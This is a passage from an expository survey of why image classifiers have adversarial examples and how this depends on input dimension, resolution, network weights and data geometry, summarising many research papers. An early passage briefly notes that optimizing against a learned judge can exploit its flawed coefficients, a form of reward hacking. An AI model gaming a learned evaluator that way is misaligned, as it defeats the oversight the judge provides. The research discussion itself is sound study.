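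More training does not necessarily repair the coefficients. When the researchers started the quadratic network from a perfect solution and continued training, its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose sharply. After 1,000 steps, the search could find errors again. The training objective rewards confidence on typical points, which the network can gain while some coefficients drift out of range.

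A near-zero error rate on random samples is therefore weak evidence that a learned proxy is safe to optimize against. Random samples test all the coefficients together, while an optimizer can move the input along the axis of a single wrong coefficient. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis applies this point to AI systems that search for actions a learned judge will approve.

Unrestricted maximization can fail even with the perfect version of this quadratic network. The network's confidence that a point belongs to the inner sphere is highest when the sum is 0, which happens only at the centre, a point on neither sphere. This is as true in two dimensions as in 500.

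### Classifiers that solve the task

Errors on this dataset are avoidable despite its high dimension. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on 50 million points instead of one million, all 500 coefficients were in the correct range. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) point out in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* that the simple rule with a cutoff at 1.15 withstands every perturbation smaller than 0.15. This is consistent with the limit on distance, which applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore wrongly describe the result as covering even an optimal classifier.

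In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) also found that the amount of data was decisive. They fitted a linear classifier to the squares of the 500 coordinates. With 1,000 training points, its error rate was below 1 in 100,000, but a search found points that it misclassified with over 99% confidence. With a large training set, the search found no such points.

The researchers also tested whether combining many models would help when data are scarce. An ensemble of 1,000 models, each fitted to a random resample of the training set, still gave the wrong answer with 96% confidence at its worst point. A second such ensemble did almost as badly on the points that the first got wrong, so the models shared their mistakes. Bayesian averaging cut the worst-case confidence to 56%. It draws many settings of the weights that are all compatible with the data, including ones that ordinary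 training would never choose. Adding a prior assumption that all the weights are similar lowered the confidence to 34%. That assumption is correct for spheres, but the researchers chose it because they already knew the answer.

In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) used high dimension to build a nearly perfect robust classifier. In many dimensions, almost all points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, while points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 from each other and 1.64 from points on the inner one. If we link every pair of points closer than about 1.49, the inner points form one dense cluster and the outer points stay isolated. These links separate the classes, except for a share of points that shrinks exponentially as n grows. However, the guarantee covers only perturbations up to 0.0375. The original network's errors were nearly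 five times as far away on average, so at 500 dimensions the improvement is smaller than "nearly perfect" suggests. The method's advantage is that the 0.0375 limit does not shrink as dimensions are added.

The choice of network matters too. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that a trained network can have a boundary that is mostly simple but has "microscopic complexities". On two concentric spheres, they found a network that classified new points well but misclassified every training point after they moved that point straight outward or inward to the other sphere.

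Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this to a mismatch between network and task. If a network of this type has no constant offsets, doubling the input doubles the output, so the output's sign stays the same. The network then always gives a point and its scaled copy on the other sphere the same label, though their true labels differ. To use distance from the centre, the network needs a large enough offset in its final layer. In their experiments, a larger offset or more training data removed the problem completely. They conclude that the problem does not carry over directly to other datasets, because few real datasets have classes that differ only in their distance from a centre.

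### Handwritten digits and photographs

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether a similar limit could hold for MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A sphere looks the same from every direction, but the digits vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Errors can therefore be much farther from typical images if they lie far out along a direction with a lot of variation.

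To see how much farther, the researchers constructed an artificial set of errors. They took the direction in which the digits vary most and counted as errors all inputs beyond a certain point along it, setting the cutoff so that 1% of the images fell into this half-space. They then compared it with the errors of real networks:

| Set of errors | Share of images | Mean distance to nearest error |
|---|---|---|
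| Half-space along the direction of most variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary image network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |
| Half-space along a direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |

The ordinary network's errors were five times closer than geometry required for a similar error rate. The adversarially trained network made twice as many errors, but they were nearly four times as far away. The search may have missed closer errors, so 5.0 is probably too high. On the spheres, networks close to the limit could not have traded accuracy for distance. On the digits, the location of a network's errors is what matters. The last row shows that a very small set of errors can be close to nearly every image if it lies along a direction in which the data hardly vary.

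The half-space is a hypothetical set of errors, so its distance of 6.59 does not show that anyone can train such a robust classifier. It does rule out any theorem that every classifier with a 1% error rate must have errors closer than that. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the method to other datasets and measures of distance. For CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value, they estimate that the geometry of the data would allow an imperfect classifier to withstand attack on more than 93% of images. They conclude that concentration of measure is not the main cause of fragility on the image benchmarks they tested. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the result for spheres as a warning about geometry, but one that probably does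 not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Part of the argument carries over to photographs if we look at random noise around one image instead of the whole dataset. Noisy copies of an image are concentrated much as points on a sphere are. If the boundary near the image is flat and the network misclassifies 1% of the copies, the nearest error is 2.3 standard deviations of the noise away. A typical noisy copy of a 224 by 224 colour image is 388 standard deviations away, about 170 times as far. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares error rates in noise with distances to the nearest error for real image networks, and finds that the boundary in a slice near an image is nearly flat. Training on noisy images and adversarial training each improved both measures on average. We should therefore expect an image network that makes occasional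 mistakes in visible noise to have errors much closer to the clean image.

Errors on the spheres also lie in different places from errors on more realistic images. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained networks on a controlled visual task with practically unlimited data. An unrestricted search for small perturbations found obvious mistakes almost everywhere. When they allowed only perturbed inputs that the task itself could have produced, 90% of these errors disappeared. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary between classes, where people would also find the images difficult.

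## What happens when only the resolution of an image changes

Changing the resolution of a set of images changes their ambient dimension without changing what they show. Researchers have enlarged small images by copying each pixel into a block, which adds coordinates but no information, and have shrunk large photographs, which removes both coordinates and fine detail.

### Enlarging images by copying pixels

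Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that this changes the best achievable robustness only by a factor of b. If, for every classifier of the original digits, a given share of images have an adversarial example within a total distance ε, then for every classifier of the enlarged digits, the same share have one within bε. The converse also holds.

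The reason is that we can convert a classifier for either size into one for the other:

- To classify a small digit with a large-image classifier, we enlarge the digit first. This copies each pixel's change b² times, so a perturbation of total distance ε grows to √(b²) × ε = bε.
- To classify a large digit with a small-image classifier, we average each block first. This divides the perturbation's total distance by at least b.

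Any robustness possible at one size is therefore possible at the other. The limit stays the same when measured in mean squared error, because the enlarged image has b² times as many coordinates. This is consistent with the concentration theorems, because copying pixels packs each class into a smaller share of the cube, and the rise in density exactly cancels the effect of the extra dimensions.

Trained networks did not always follow the limit. With ordinary training, they were far easier to fool on enlarged digits, even measured by total distance. Since the enlarged task is no harder, Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the training. With adversarial training, the total distance needed to fool a network doubled each time the image width doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, as the theorem predicts for the limit. The researchers suspect that these networks were close to the limit. The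 doubling is weak evidence for that, because any network that in effect averages each block back into one pixel would show the same doubling, however easy it was to fool on the original digits.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared two ten-class datasets of almost equal dimension: CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 coordinates, and 56 by 56 digits, with 3,136. The photographs were much easier to attack under both kinds of training, so the number of coordinates cannot explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of the images. Neighbouring pixels are less alike in photographs than in digits, which spreads the classes out more and lowers the theoretical limit on robustness. This may be part of the explanation, but the half-space estimates by Prescott, Zhang and Evans put the limit for CIFAR-10 far above what any trained network achieves. Contrast is a simpler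 factor. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read a digit after every pixel has changed by a quarter of the full range.

### Robust classifiers need localized data

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that the condition mentioned earlier is necessary for robust classification of high-dimensional data: at least one class must have a localized distribution, packed into an exponentially small share of the input space. They call such distributions "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is strongest for data that are spread out.

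Suppose that all inputs lie in a ball B of radius 1 in n dimensions. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Let A be the region that the classifier labels "cat", and let S be the part of A that lies more than ε from its edge. If the classifier is robust on cats, nearly all cats are in S.
2. Draw a ball of radius ε around every point of S. All of these balls fit inside A, so A is at least as large as S thickened by ε.
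3. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality sets a minimum size for a thickened set. Here it gives vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(S)^(1/n) + ε vol(B)^(1/n).
4. Since A is no larger than B, it follows that vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ vol(A), which is at most e^(−εn) vol(A).

With ε = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, S takes up less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰ of A. Taking 10% off the radius of a ball in that many dimensions shrinks its volume by the same factor, so a class can be localized without lying on anything like a thin surface. The theorem is also weak when one class dominates. If 95% of the images show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly robust on 95% of them.

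People can still recognize photographs after small perturbations, so Pal and colleagues infer that photographs are probably localized and that the theorems predicting universal fragility therefore don't apply to them.

Localization is not enough for robustness, because all the classes could be concentrated in the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the regions are also well separated, meaning that few members of any class lie within 2ε of another class's region. This classifier gives each region's label to everything within ε of it.

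They illustrate this with two classes on a sphere. Members of the first class lie within 0.1 of a chosen point, and their distances from it are uniform between 0 and 0.1, so the class gets denser toward the point. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class's density has no upper bound, so the sphere theorem guarantees nothing, and a single flat cut between the classes makes a robust classifier. In any number of dimensions, a perturbation of 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across the cut.

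These results show that a robust classifier exists, but not how to train one. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extends the theory to attackers who may change only a few pixels, and builds a defence on it. The defence worked on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images. The theory applies equally to more complicated datasets, but the defence was harder to train on them.

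### Shrinking real photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured both localization and fragility as the resolution of real images rises. They built three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of seeds from 15 vegetables.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

To measure localization, the researchers fitted a box around each class, with its sides along the class's principal directions, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/n. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the typical side of the box is e^(−λ). The volume shrinks exponentially if λ stays constant as n grows, and faster if λ rises. The method needs more images than dimensions, so they used images only 32 to 96 pixels a side and made at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals.

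| Dataset | λ of average class, 32 pixels | λ of average class, 96 pixels | λ of whole dataset, 32 pixels | λ of whole dataset, 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the typical side of a class's box falls from 0.45 to 0.05. Part of the rise in λ is probably an artifact, because at 96 pixels there are 27,648 dimensions and not many more images, and estimates from so few images understate the spread along the thinnest directions. But even if λ were much lower, the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues would guarantee nothing about these images. With localized classes, the theorem's bound is above zero only if the mean squared error of the perturbation is roughly λ/π or more. For λ = 0.80, this means changing a typical pixel by half of its full range, whereas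 real attacks need changes of a few hundredths or less.

The last two columns show that most of the localization is common to the whole dataset. All the photographs are smooth in similar ways, which does not separate pictures of pizza from pictures of macarons. Robustness also requires separation between the classes, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues regard as generally intractable to assess for real images.

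They then attacked trained networks at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The networks used four designs: three standard image networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and one built on CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained on captioned images. Each design was tested with no defence, with adversarial training, and with each of two methods for cleaning up the image before classifying it. Across three datasets and four resolutions, this made 192 networks. For each network, they found how large a change, measured by mean squared error, was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

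As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the error needed to fool the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB. The same trend appeared at other success rates. Higher resolution should have made the networks safer if the data's localization protected them.

The larger factors need care because the most robust network sometimes changed with resolution. On VegSeed, an EfficientNet did best at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 did best at every higher resolution. Taken on its own, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 got worse by a factor of 5.6, about the same as on Food-30. Networks for larger images were generally more accurate on unaltered images, so they could still get more images right under very small perturbations.

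The network could be made to give every possible wrong answer from every starting class, but forcing a specific one took a somewhat larger perturbation than causing any error at all. Averaged over target classes, the mean squared error had to be 3.8 times as large for VegSeed at 64 pixels and 2.3 times as large at 400 pixels. For Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. Measured as distance, these perturbations were 50% to 95% larger. On ResynthDB the ratio fell and then rose, perhaps because the perturbations became so small that the estimates were unreliable.

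### Total distance or error per pixel

The finding that larger images are easier to attack depends on the unit. The last two columns of this table are conversions of the published errors for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which was the most robust Food-30 network at every resolution:

| Pixels per side | Mean squared error | Typical change per coordinate, in 8-bit steps | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
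| 64 | 0.000316 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 0.000149 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 0.0000865 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 0.0000568 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

The attacker has to move a large image 2.6 times as far as a small one. But the total size of an image grows 6.25-fold over the same range, so the distance relative to the image's size falls by more than half. Larger images would be harder to attack under a fixed limit on total distance, but easier if the change has to be faint at every pixel.

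The relative measure makes more sense for questions about what people notice. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue for it on the grounds that the eye is sensitive to the ratio between the power of the image and the power of the noise. Total distance is just as legitimate for measuring how far errors lie from the data in input space, and by that measure errors moved farther from the Food-30 images as the number of dimensions grew.

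On ResynthDB, by contrast, the total distance for the best network at each resolution hardly changed (0.9 at 64 pixels and 1.2 at 400). The total distance for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 0.8 to 0.3, so this network became more fragile in both units. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger where a task relies on weak cues, and the traces that distinguish one image generator from another are presumably faint.

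### Sensitivity that comes from the network

The explanations so far all start from the data, but Goodfellow and colleagues started from the network. They argued that many tiny changes add up in a linear model. They tested a truly linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Its error rate rose to 99% when they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction.

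Their argument predicts that the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, if the typical weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that it does not. Networks with more inputs have smaller weights, and this reduces the growth to √d. They prove it for networks before training, when the weights are still random:

1. A small perturbation changes the network's loss by approximately the gradient (the list of the loss's sensitivities to each coordinate) multiplied by the perturbation. If each coordinate may change by at most ε, the largest possible increase is ε times the sum of the sizes of these sensitivities.
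2. Standard practice is to draw each starting weight at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs that its neuron has. This keeps signals equally strong from layer to layer.
3. If a single neuron reads all d coordinates, its sensitivity to each one is a weight of size about 1/√d. The attacker gains ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.
4. In a deep network, the output's sensitivity to one coordinate is a sum over all paths from that coordinate to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or nothing if it passes through an inactive neuron. The weights are random with mean zero, so the cross terms cancel on average, and the expected square of the sum equals the sum of the expected squares.
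5. A neuron with k inputs multiplies a path's expected square by 1/k. The weight has variance 2/k, and the neuron is active half the time.
6. Now take a random walk that starts at the output and keeps stepping back to a randomly chosen input of the current neuron. The product of the 1/k factors along a path is the probability that the walk follows that path. The walk always ends at some coordinate of the image, so these probabilities add up to 1.
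7. The squared sensitivities therefore sum to 1 on average, whatever the network's depth or width. With d coordinates, each sensitivity is about 1/√d in size, and the attacker again gains ε√d.

The proof covers ordinary layered networks, including convolutional ones, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. It does not cover residual networks, because their shortcuts around layers break the assumption about weights.

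In the theorem for random networks, the gradient has the same total length at every resolution, so the total distance needed to change the output should stay constant and the mean squared error should fall in inverse proportion to d, which is 39-fold from 64 to 400 pixels per side. In the theorem about enlarged digits, the mean squared error stays constant and the total distance grows 6.25-fold. The robust Food-30 network is about halfway between these two predictions on a logarithmic scale. The error threshold for an undefended MobileNet on the same photographs fell 28-fold, which is much closer to the prediction for random networks. On ResynthDB, the threshold for an undefended ResNet-50 fell about 130-fold, which neither theorem predicts.

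Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the √d growth persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at all sizes. After ordinary training, the sum of the sensitivities still grew as √d, and the networks for larger images were easier to fool. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on size and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. At a given accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally robust at every size, which Shafahi and colleagues proved is possible.

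Sensitivity grew with √d only on test images. On the training images, sensitivities shrank during training and stopped depending on image size, even without adversarial training, while on test images they rose. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training examples, networks tend to revert to the sensitivities they had before training. If that is right, the theorem about random weights is more informative about trained networks than one would expect. Training longer for the last few points of accuracy also greatly increased sensitivity.

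In a second experiment, the researchers shrank a 12-class set of photographs, originally 256 pixels a side, and trained networks on each size, so the larger images contained real extra detail. Vulnerability after ordinary training rose with size much as before. But adversarial training now gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-sized photographs than on the shrunken ones. This seems to conflict with the later results of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, but the attacks differed greatly in strength. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.08% of its range, while fooling the best 400-pixel Food-30 network typically required changes nearly ten times as large. Under very weak attacks, the extra accuracy that comes with detail can outweigh the extra fragility.

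The design of a network can also reduce the dependence on size. Many networks shrink the image in stages. If they do this by averaging k neighbouring values, the fixed weights are 1/k instead of about 1/√k, and the theorem predicts smaller gradients. If a network did all its shrinking this way, its total sensitivity would no longer increase with image size. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with averaging were more robust than others of similar accuracy, but less so than predicted. Training had increased their gradients about tenfold.

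Some evidence counts against the linear explanation. The networks in question are made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the pieces between an image and its adversarial version. A step in an adversarial direction crossed significantly more pieces than a step in a random direction, and the paper concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false. This does refute the idea that the two images lie on the same piece. But the count doesn't measure how much the slope changes from one piece to the next, and a function with many slight changes in slope can still be nearly linear. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average gradient predicted a CIFAR-10 network's vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever of several training methods they used. The linear approximation is only rough, however. On their largest images, gradients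 around a test image were on average twice as large as at the image itself.

### Proofs for networks with random weights

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculated the size of the gradient. To conclude from this that a small step changes the output, one must also know that the gradient stays similar along the step. Later theorems fill this gap for random networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends earlier proofs, which covered networks with two layers or with rapidly narrowing layers, to any fixed depth and a wide range of widths. For any given input, a single step along the gradient very probably reverses the sign of the output, and the step is only about 1/√d as long as the input. For a 224 by 224 colour image, 1/√d is 0.26%, though the theorem's bound also includes a constant factor that grows with depth.

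The simplest example is a random linear function, which multiplies each input value by a random weight and adds up the results. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the terms nearly cancel and the output is small compared with what it would be if the input and weights were aligned. A short step along the direction of the weights is therefore enough to reverse the output's sign. Bartlett and colleagues show that the gradient of a random deep network hardly changes within a fairly large distance of the input, so the network behaves like the linear function there.

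The theorem needs some limit on depth. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network gives almost the same output for every input, which makes it useless but also means that no small step can reverse its output.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the restriction on width, which had left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks were an exception. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. They also point out that this line of work, unlike the concentration theorems, explains why a single step along the gradient finds an adversarial example.

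*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* covers convolutional networks of any fixed depth and any width. Its proof is shorter but gives no method for finding adversarial examples. The dimension d in its theorem is the number of channels at each position, not the number of pixels. A colour image has only three channels, so the theorem, applied directly, does not guarantee that a small adversarial perturbation exists, whatever the image's resolution.

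All these theorems concern untrained networks. Montanari and Wu cite one result for trained networks, but it applies only to networks with two layers and at most about √d training examples. For CIFAR-10 that would be about 55 images, while the dataset has tens of thousands. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour.

### Separating the data from the network

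Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether high-resolution networks are fragile because of the geometry of the input space, the structure of real images or the design of the networks.

The averaging argument for digits also shows that a classifier with 480,000 input dimensions does not have to be as fragile as the ones in the study. It could average each 400-pixel photograph down to 64 pixels and pass the result to a robust 64-pixel network. Averaging never increases the mean squared error of a perturbation, so the combined classifier would be at least as robust per pixel as the small network. For Food-30, fooling it would take more than five times the error that fooled the best 400-pixel network, though it would lose fine detail and probably some accuracy.

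The experiments give conflicting evidence about why networks that receive the detail become more fragile. The CLIP-based networks resize every image to 224 by 224 before processing it, so their number of inputs never changed. Yet the error needed to fool the undefended ones fell about 6-fold on Food-30 and 10-fold on VegSeed as the resolution of the dataset rose. More inputs to the network cannot explain that drop. The cause must be the images, which gain detail that is useful but easy to disturb, or the attacker's freedom to use finer patterns.

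Other experiments add pixels without adding detail, and networks still become more vulnerable to attack. Shafahi and Simon-Gabriel each found this when copying pixels. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports the same result after adding plain grey pixels, which any classifier could ignore, to images of digits and clothing. Since the added pixels contain nothing new to learn, the network or its training seems to be at fault. But besides increasing the number of inputs, these experiments let the attacker use patterns that no training image contains, such as differences between copies of the same pixel or marks on the grey padding, and ordinary training gives the network no reason to ignore them.

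## Directions in which the training data do not vary

In the simplest models, the random initial values of a network's weights cause it to react to patterns that its training images never contain.

Each step of gradient descent on a linear classifier adds some multiple of each training example to the weight vector w, so the total change in w is a weighted sum of training examples. If all the examples lie in a subspace, that sum lies in it too, and the part of w at right angles to the subspace never changes. For instance, if the bottom row of pixels is black (zero) in every training image, the weights on that row keep their random initial values.

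These leftover weights have no effect on real inputs, but an attacker can use them. Suppose the starting weights have the usual variance of 1/n and the data occupy only 20 of the n directions. The leftover part of w then has a length of about 1, so a step of length t along it changes the score by about t. An image with a score of 3 needs a step of length 3 to change its label. Spread evenly, that step changes each coordinate by about 14 eight-bit levels in an image with 3,072 coordinates, which people would see as grain, but by only about 2 in an image with 150,528. The same direction works for every image, and moving along it doesn't make an image more like the other class.

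Real photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, find that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. The other 2,856 directions account for the remaining 5%. Gradient descent corrects the weights along those directions slowly. In a linear model with squared error, each step multiplies the error in the weight along a given direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the variance of the data along that direction. Training becomes unstable if η is much larger than 1/λ for the direction with the most variance. Among the CIFAR-10 trucks, the largest and smallest variances differ by a factor of more than ten million, so correcting the slowest weights would take at least ten million steps.

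### Leftover weights in two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive; otherwise the unit is inactive and outputs zero. The data lie in a flat subspace, and ℓ of the n input directions are at right angles to it. Training changes only the hidden units' weights. The proof runs as follows:

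1. Every hidden unit keeps its starting weights along the ℓ unused directions, for the reason given above.
2. At any data point, the leftover weights of the active units add up to a slope in the output. If k of the m units are active, this slope is very probably at least √(kℓ/(2mn)). With half the units active and nearly all directions unused, that is about 0.5.
3. A steep slope doesn't guarantee a change of label, because units may switch on or off along the way. The proof therefore uses a different step. It adds up the leftover weights of all units that count against the current answer and subtracts those of all units that count for it.
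4. In many dimensions, these random lists of weights are nearly at right angles to one another. The step therefore raises the input of every unit that opposes the answer and raises none of the others.

The label changes after a step of length at most 8√2 · |output| · (m/k′) · √(n/ℓ), where k′ is the number of active units that oppose the answer. The direction of the step is the same for every input, apart from its sign.

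This theorem is informative only for very large inputs. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²n), so it covers networks of up to eight hidden units with 3,072 inputs and about 200 with 150,528. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a limitation of their proof technique. The constants are also loose. If a quarter of the units are active and oppose the answer, the bound is about 45 times the output, while an image whose coordinates all have magnitude 1 has length 55 at the smaller input size and 388 at the larger.

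If leftover weights are the problem, two easy remedies are to start training from smaller weights or to add a penalty that shrinks all weights a little at every training step. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights in a three-layer network, on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. The network became harder to fool by moving inputs out of the data's subspace, but moving them within it worked almost as well as before.

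### Faint clues spread over many coordinates

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song dispute that leftover weights are the main cause. If training continues long enough, the trained part of the weights grows until the leftover part is negligible beside it. In their simulations, smaller starting weights and a weight penalty made networks only slightly more robust.

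Their own explanation starts from clusters of points with d intrinsic dimensions, which they place in a space of D dimensions. They then shift each cluster by a small random amount in each of the D coordinates. All members of a cluster share its shift, so the network learns to use the shift as a clue to their label. In an image, the shift might look like a very faint background pattern. An attacker can cancel this pattern and add one that points to the other label.

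As the gap between the input dimension D and the data's own dimension d grows, the total distance needed by an attack that can leave the data's d dimensions falls at first and then levels off. The largest change to any one coordinate goes to zero, because the effects of more and more tiny changes add up. An attack that stays within the d dimensions needs a similar total distance, but it can't spread the change as thinly, so the largest change to a coordinate doesn't go to zero.

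This mechanism differs from leftover weights because the data do vary along these directions, though only between clusters. The clue is useful on ordinary inputs, so more training would not remove the network's reliance on it.

Both mechanisms predict that the gap matters more than ambient dimension alone, and simulations support this. When Haldar and colleagues narrowed the gap by raising d while holding D at 2,000, the networks became more robust. They also widened the gap in real photographs of dogs and churches by increasing the image width from 64 to 320 pixels. One neighbour-based estimate of intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31, but the networks for larger images were easier to fool, as in the resolution study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. Part of this added vulnerability comes from the way it was measured, because a fixed limit on each pixel's change allows a total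 distance five times as large at 320 pixels as at 64.

### A classifier that ignores the extra directions

Unused directions can make a network easier to fool, though they don't have to. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, study *codimension*, the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the surface that the data lie on. One of their datasets has two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3 and 1,000 training points on each. Adding coordinates that are always zero raises the codimension without changing the task. Ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose to 500.

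A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, classified the same adversarial examples almost perfectly at every codimension. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving a point a distance z at right angles to the space that holds all the training data adds z² to its squared distance from every training example. The closest example stays the same, and so does the label. The errors along the extra directions therefore come from the kind of function a network fits.

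On MNIST, perturbations designed to fool an adversarially trained network cut its accuracy to 0%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on the same images. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, but the resulting images had begun to look like digits of the wrong class, so some of the classifier's answers were arguably correct.

Adversarial training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In a second dataset, the two classes were parallel flat squares, 2 apart. The researchers trained a network to withstand any perturbation of length up to 1 around 450 training points, but it still made errors at distances below 1, and these distances shrank as the codimension grew. They attribute the errors to the small volume that training covers. A robust classifier has to be right everywhere within a distance of 1 of the squares, but balls of radius 1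 around the training points fill at most π/n of that region, or 3% when n = 100.

That figure exaggerates the difficulty, because almost all of the region's volume is near its outer edge. If every point on a square is within 0.5 of a training example, the balls contain everything up to 0.87 directly above or below the square. This takes 1,682 training points, and neither that number nor the 0.87 depends on n. With that many points the network became more robust, but it was still less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. So the amount of data is only part of the reason the network fell short.

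Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report that adversarial perturbations point almost straight off the data surface. For the circles, 88% were within 10 degrees of a right angle to the surface at codimension 1, and 93% at codimension 500. Only 11% of random directions would be that close to a right angle at codimension 1, so the 88% is strong evidence. At codimension 500, where the space has 501 dimensions, more than 99.9% of random directions would be, so the 93% is no evidence for the claim.

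### How many directions an attacker needs

An attacker may control only some of the input, such as one of several sensors. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, restricted attacks to randomly chosen subspaces of k dimensions out of n. They tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For a given network, success depended almost entirely on one quantity:

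- ε · k/n when the limit ε was on the largest change to any coordinate
- ε · √(k/n) when the limit was on the total distance

Both formulas follow from a linear model with weights w. If the attacker can change k coordinates by ε each, the largest change in the output is ε times the sum of the absolute values of k weights instead of n. If the limit is on total distance, the largest change is proportional to the length of w's projection onto the subspace, which for a random subspace is about √(k/n) times the length of w.

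An attacker who can change only a random tenth of the coordinates therefore needs ten times the change per coordinate, or about three times the total distance. Success fell sharply only when k was below about 10% of n, probably because the unrestricted attacks were stronger than necessary. The formula for total distance has the same form as the factor √(n/ℓ) in Melamed's bound, and it implies that additional unconstrained directions soon make little difference. Raising their share from 50% to 99% reduces the total distance needed by less than a third. In photographs, the share is already near the top of this range. A defence that blocks a random 90% of directions would only triple the distance.

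Godfrey and colleagues chose subspaces at random, but attackers can choose more effective ones. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the worst directions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they found the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50. They also measured the distance to an error in random directions between these.

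The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction. For an ordinary network, even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see, while for an adversarially trained network, perturbations became noticeable at about the twentieth. This is evidence against an early idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets, which an attacker reaches only by luck. This evidence is limited because fifty directions are under 2% of the total, and because the researchers left out directions in which they found no error before some pixel went out of range. For the ordinary network, that could be up to 60% of the sampled directions.

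### The dimension of what a network accepts

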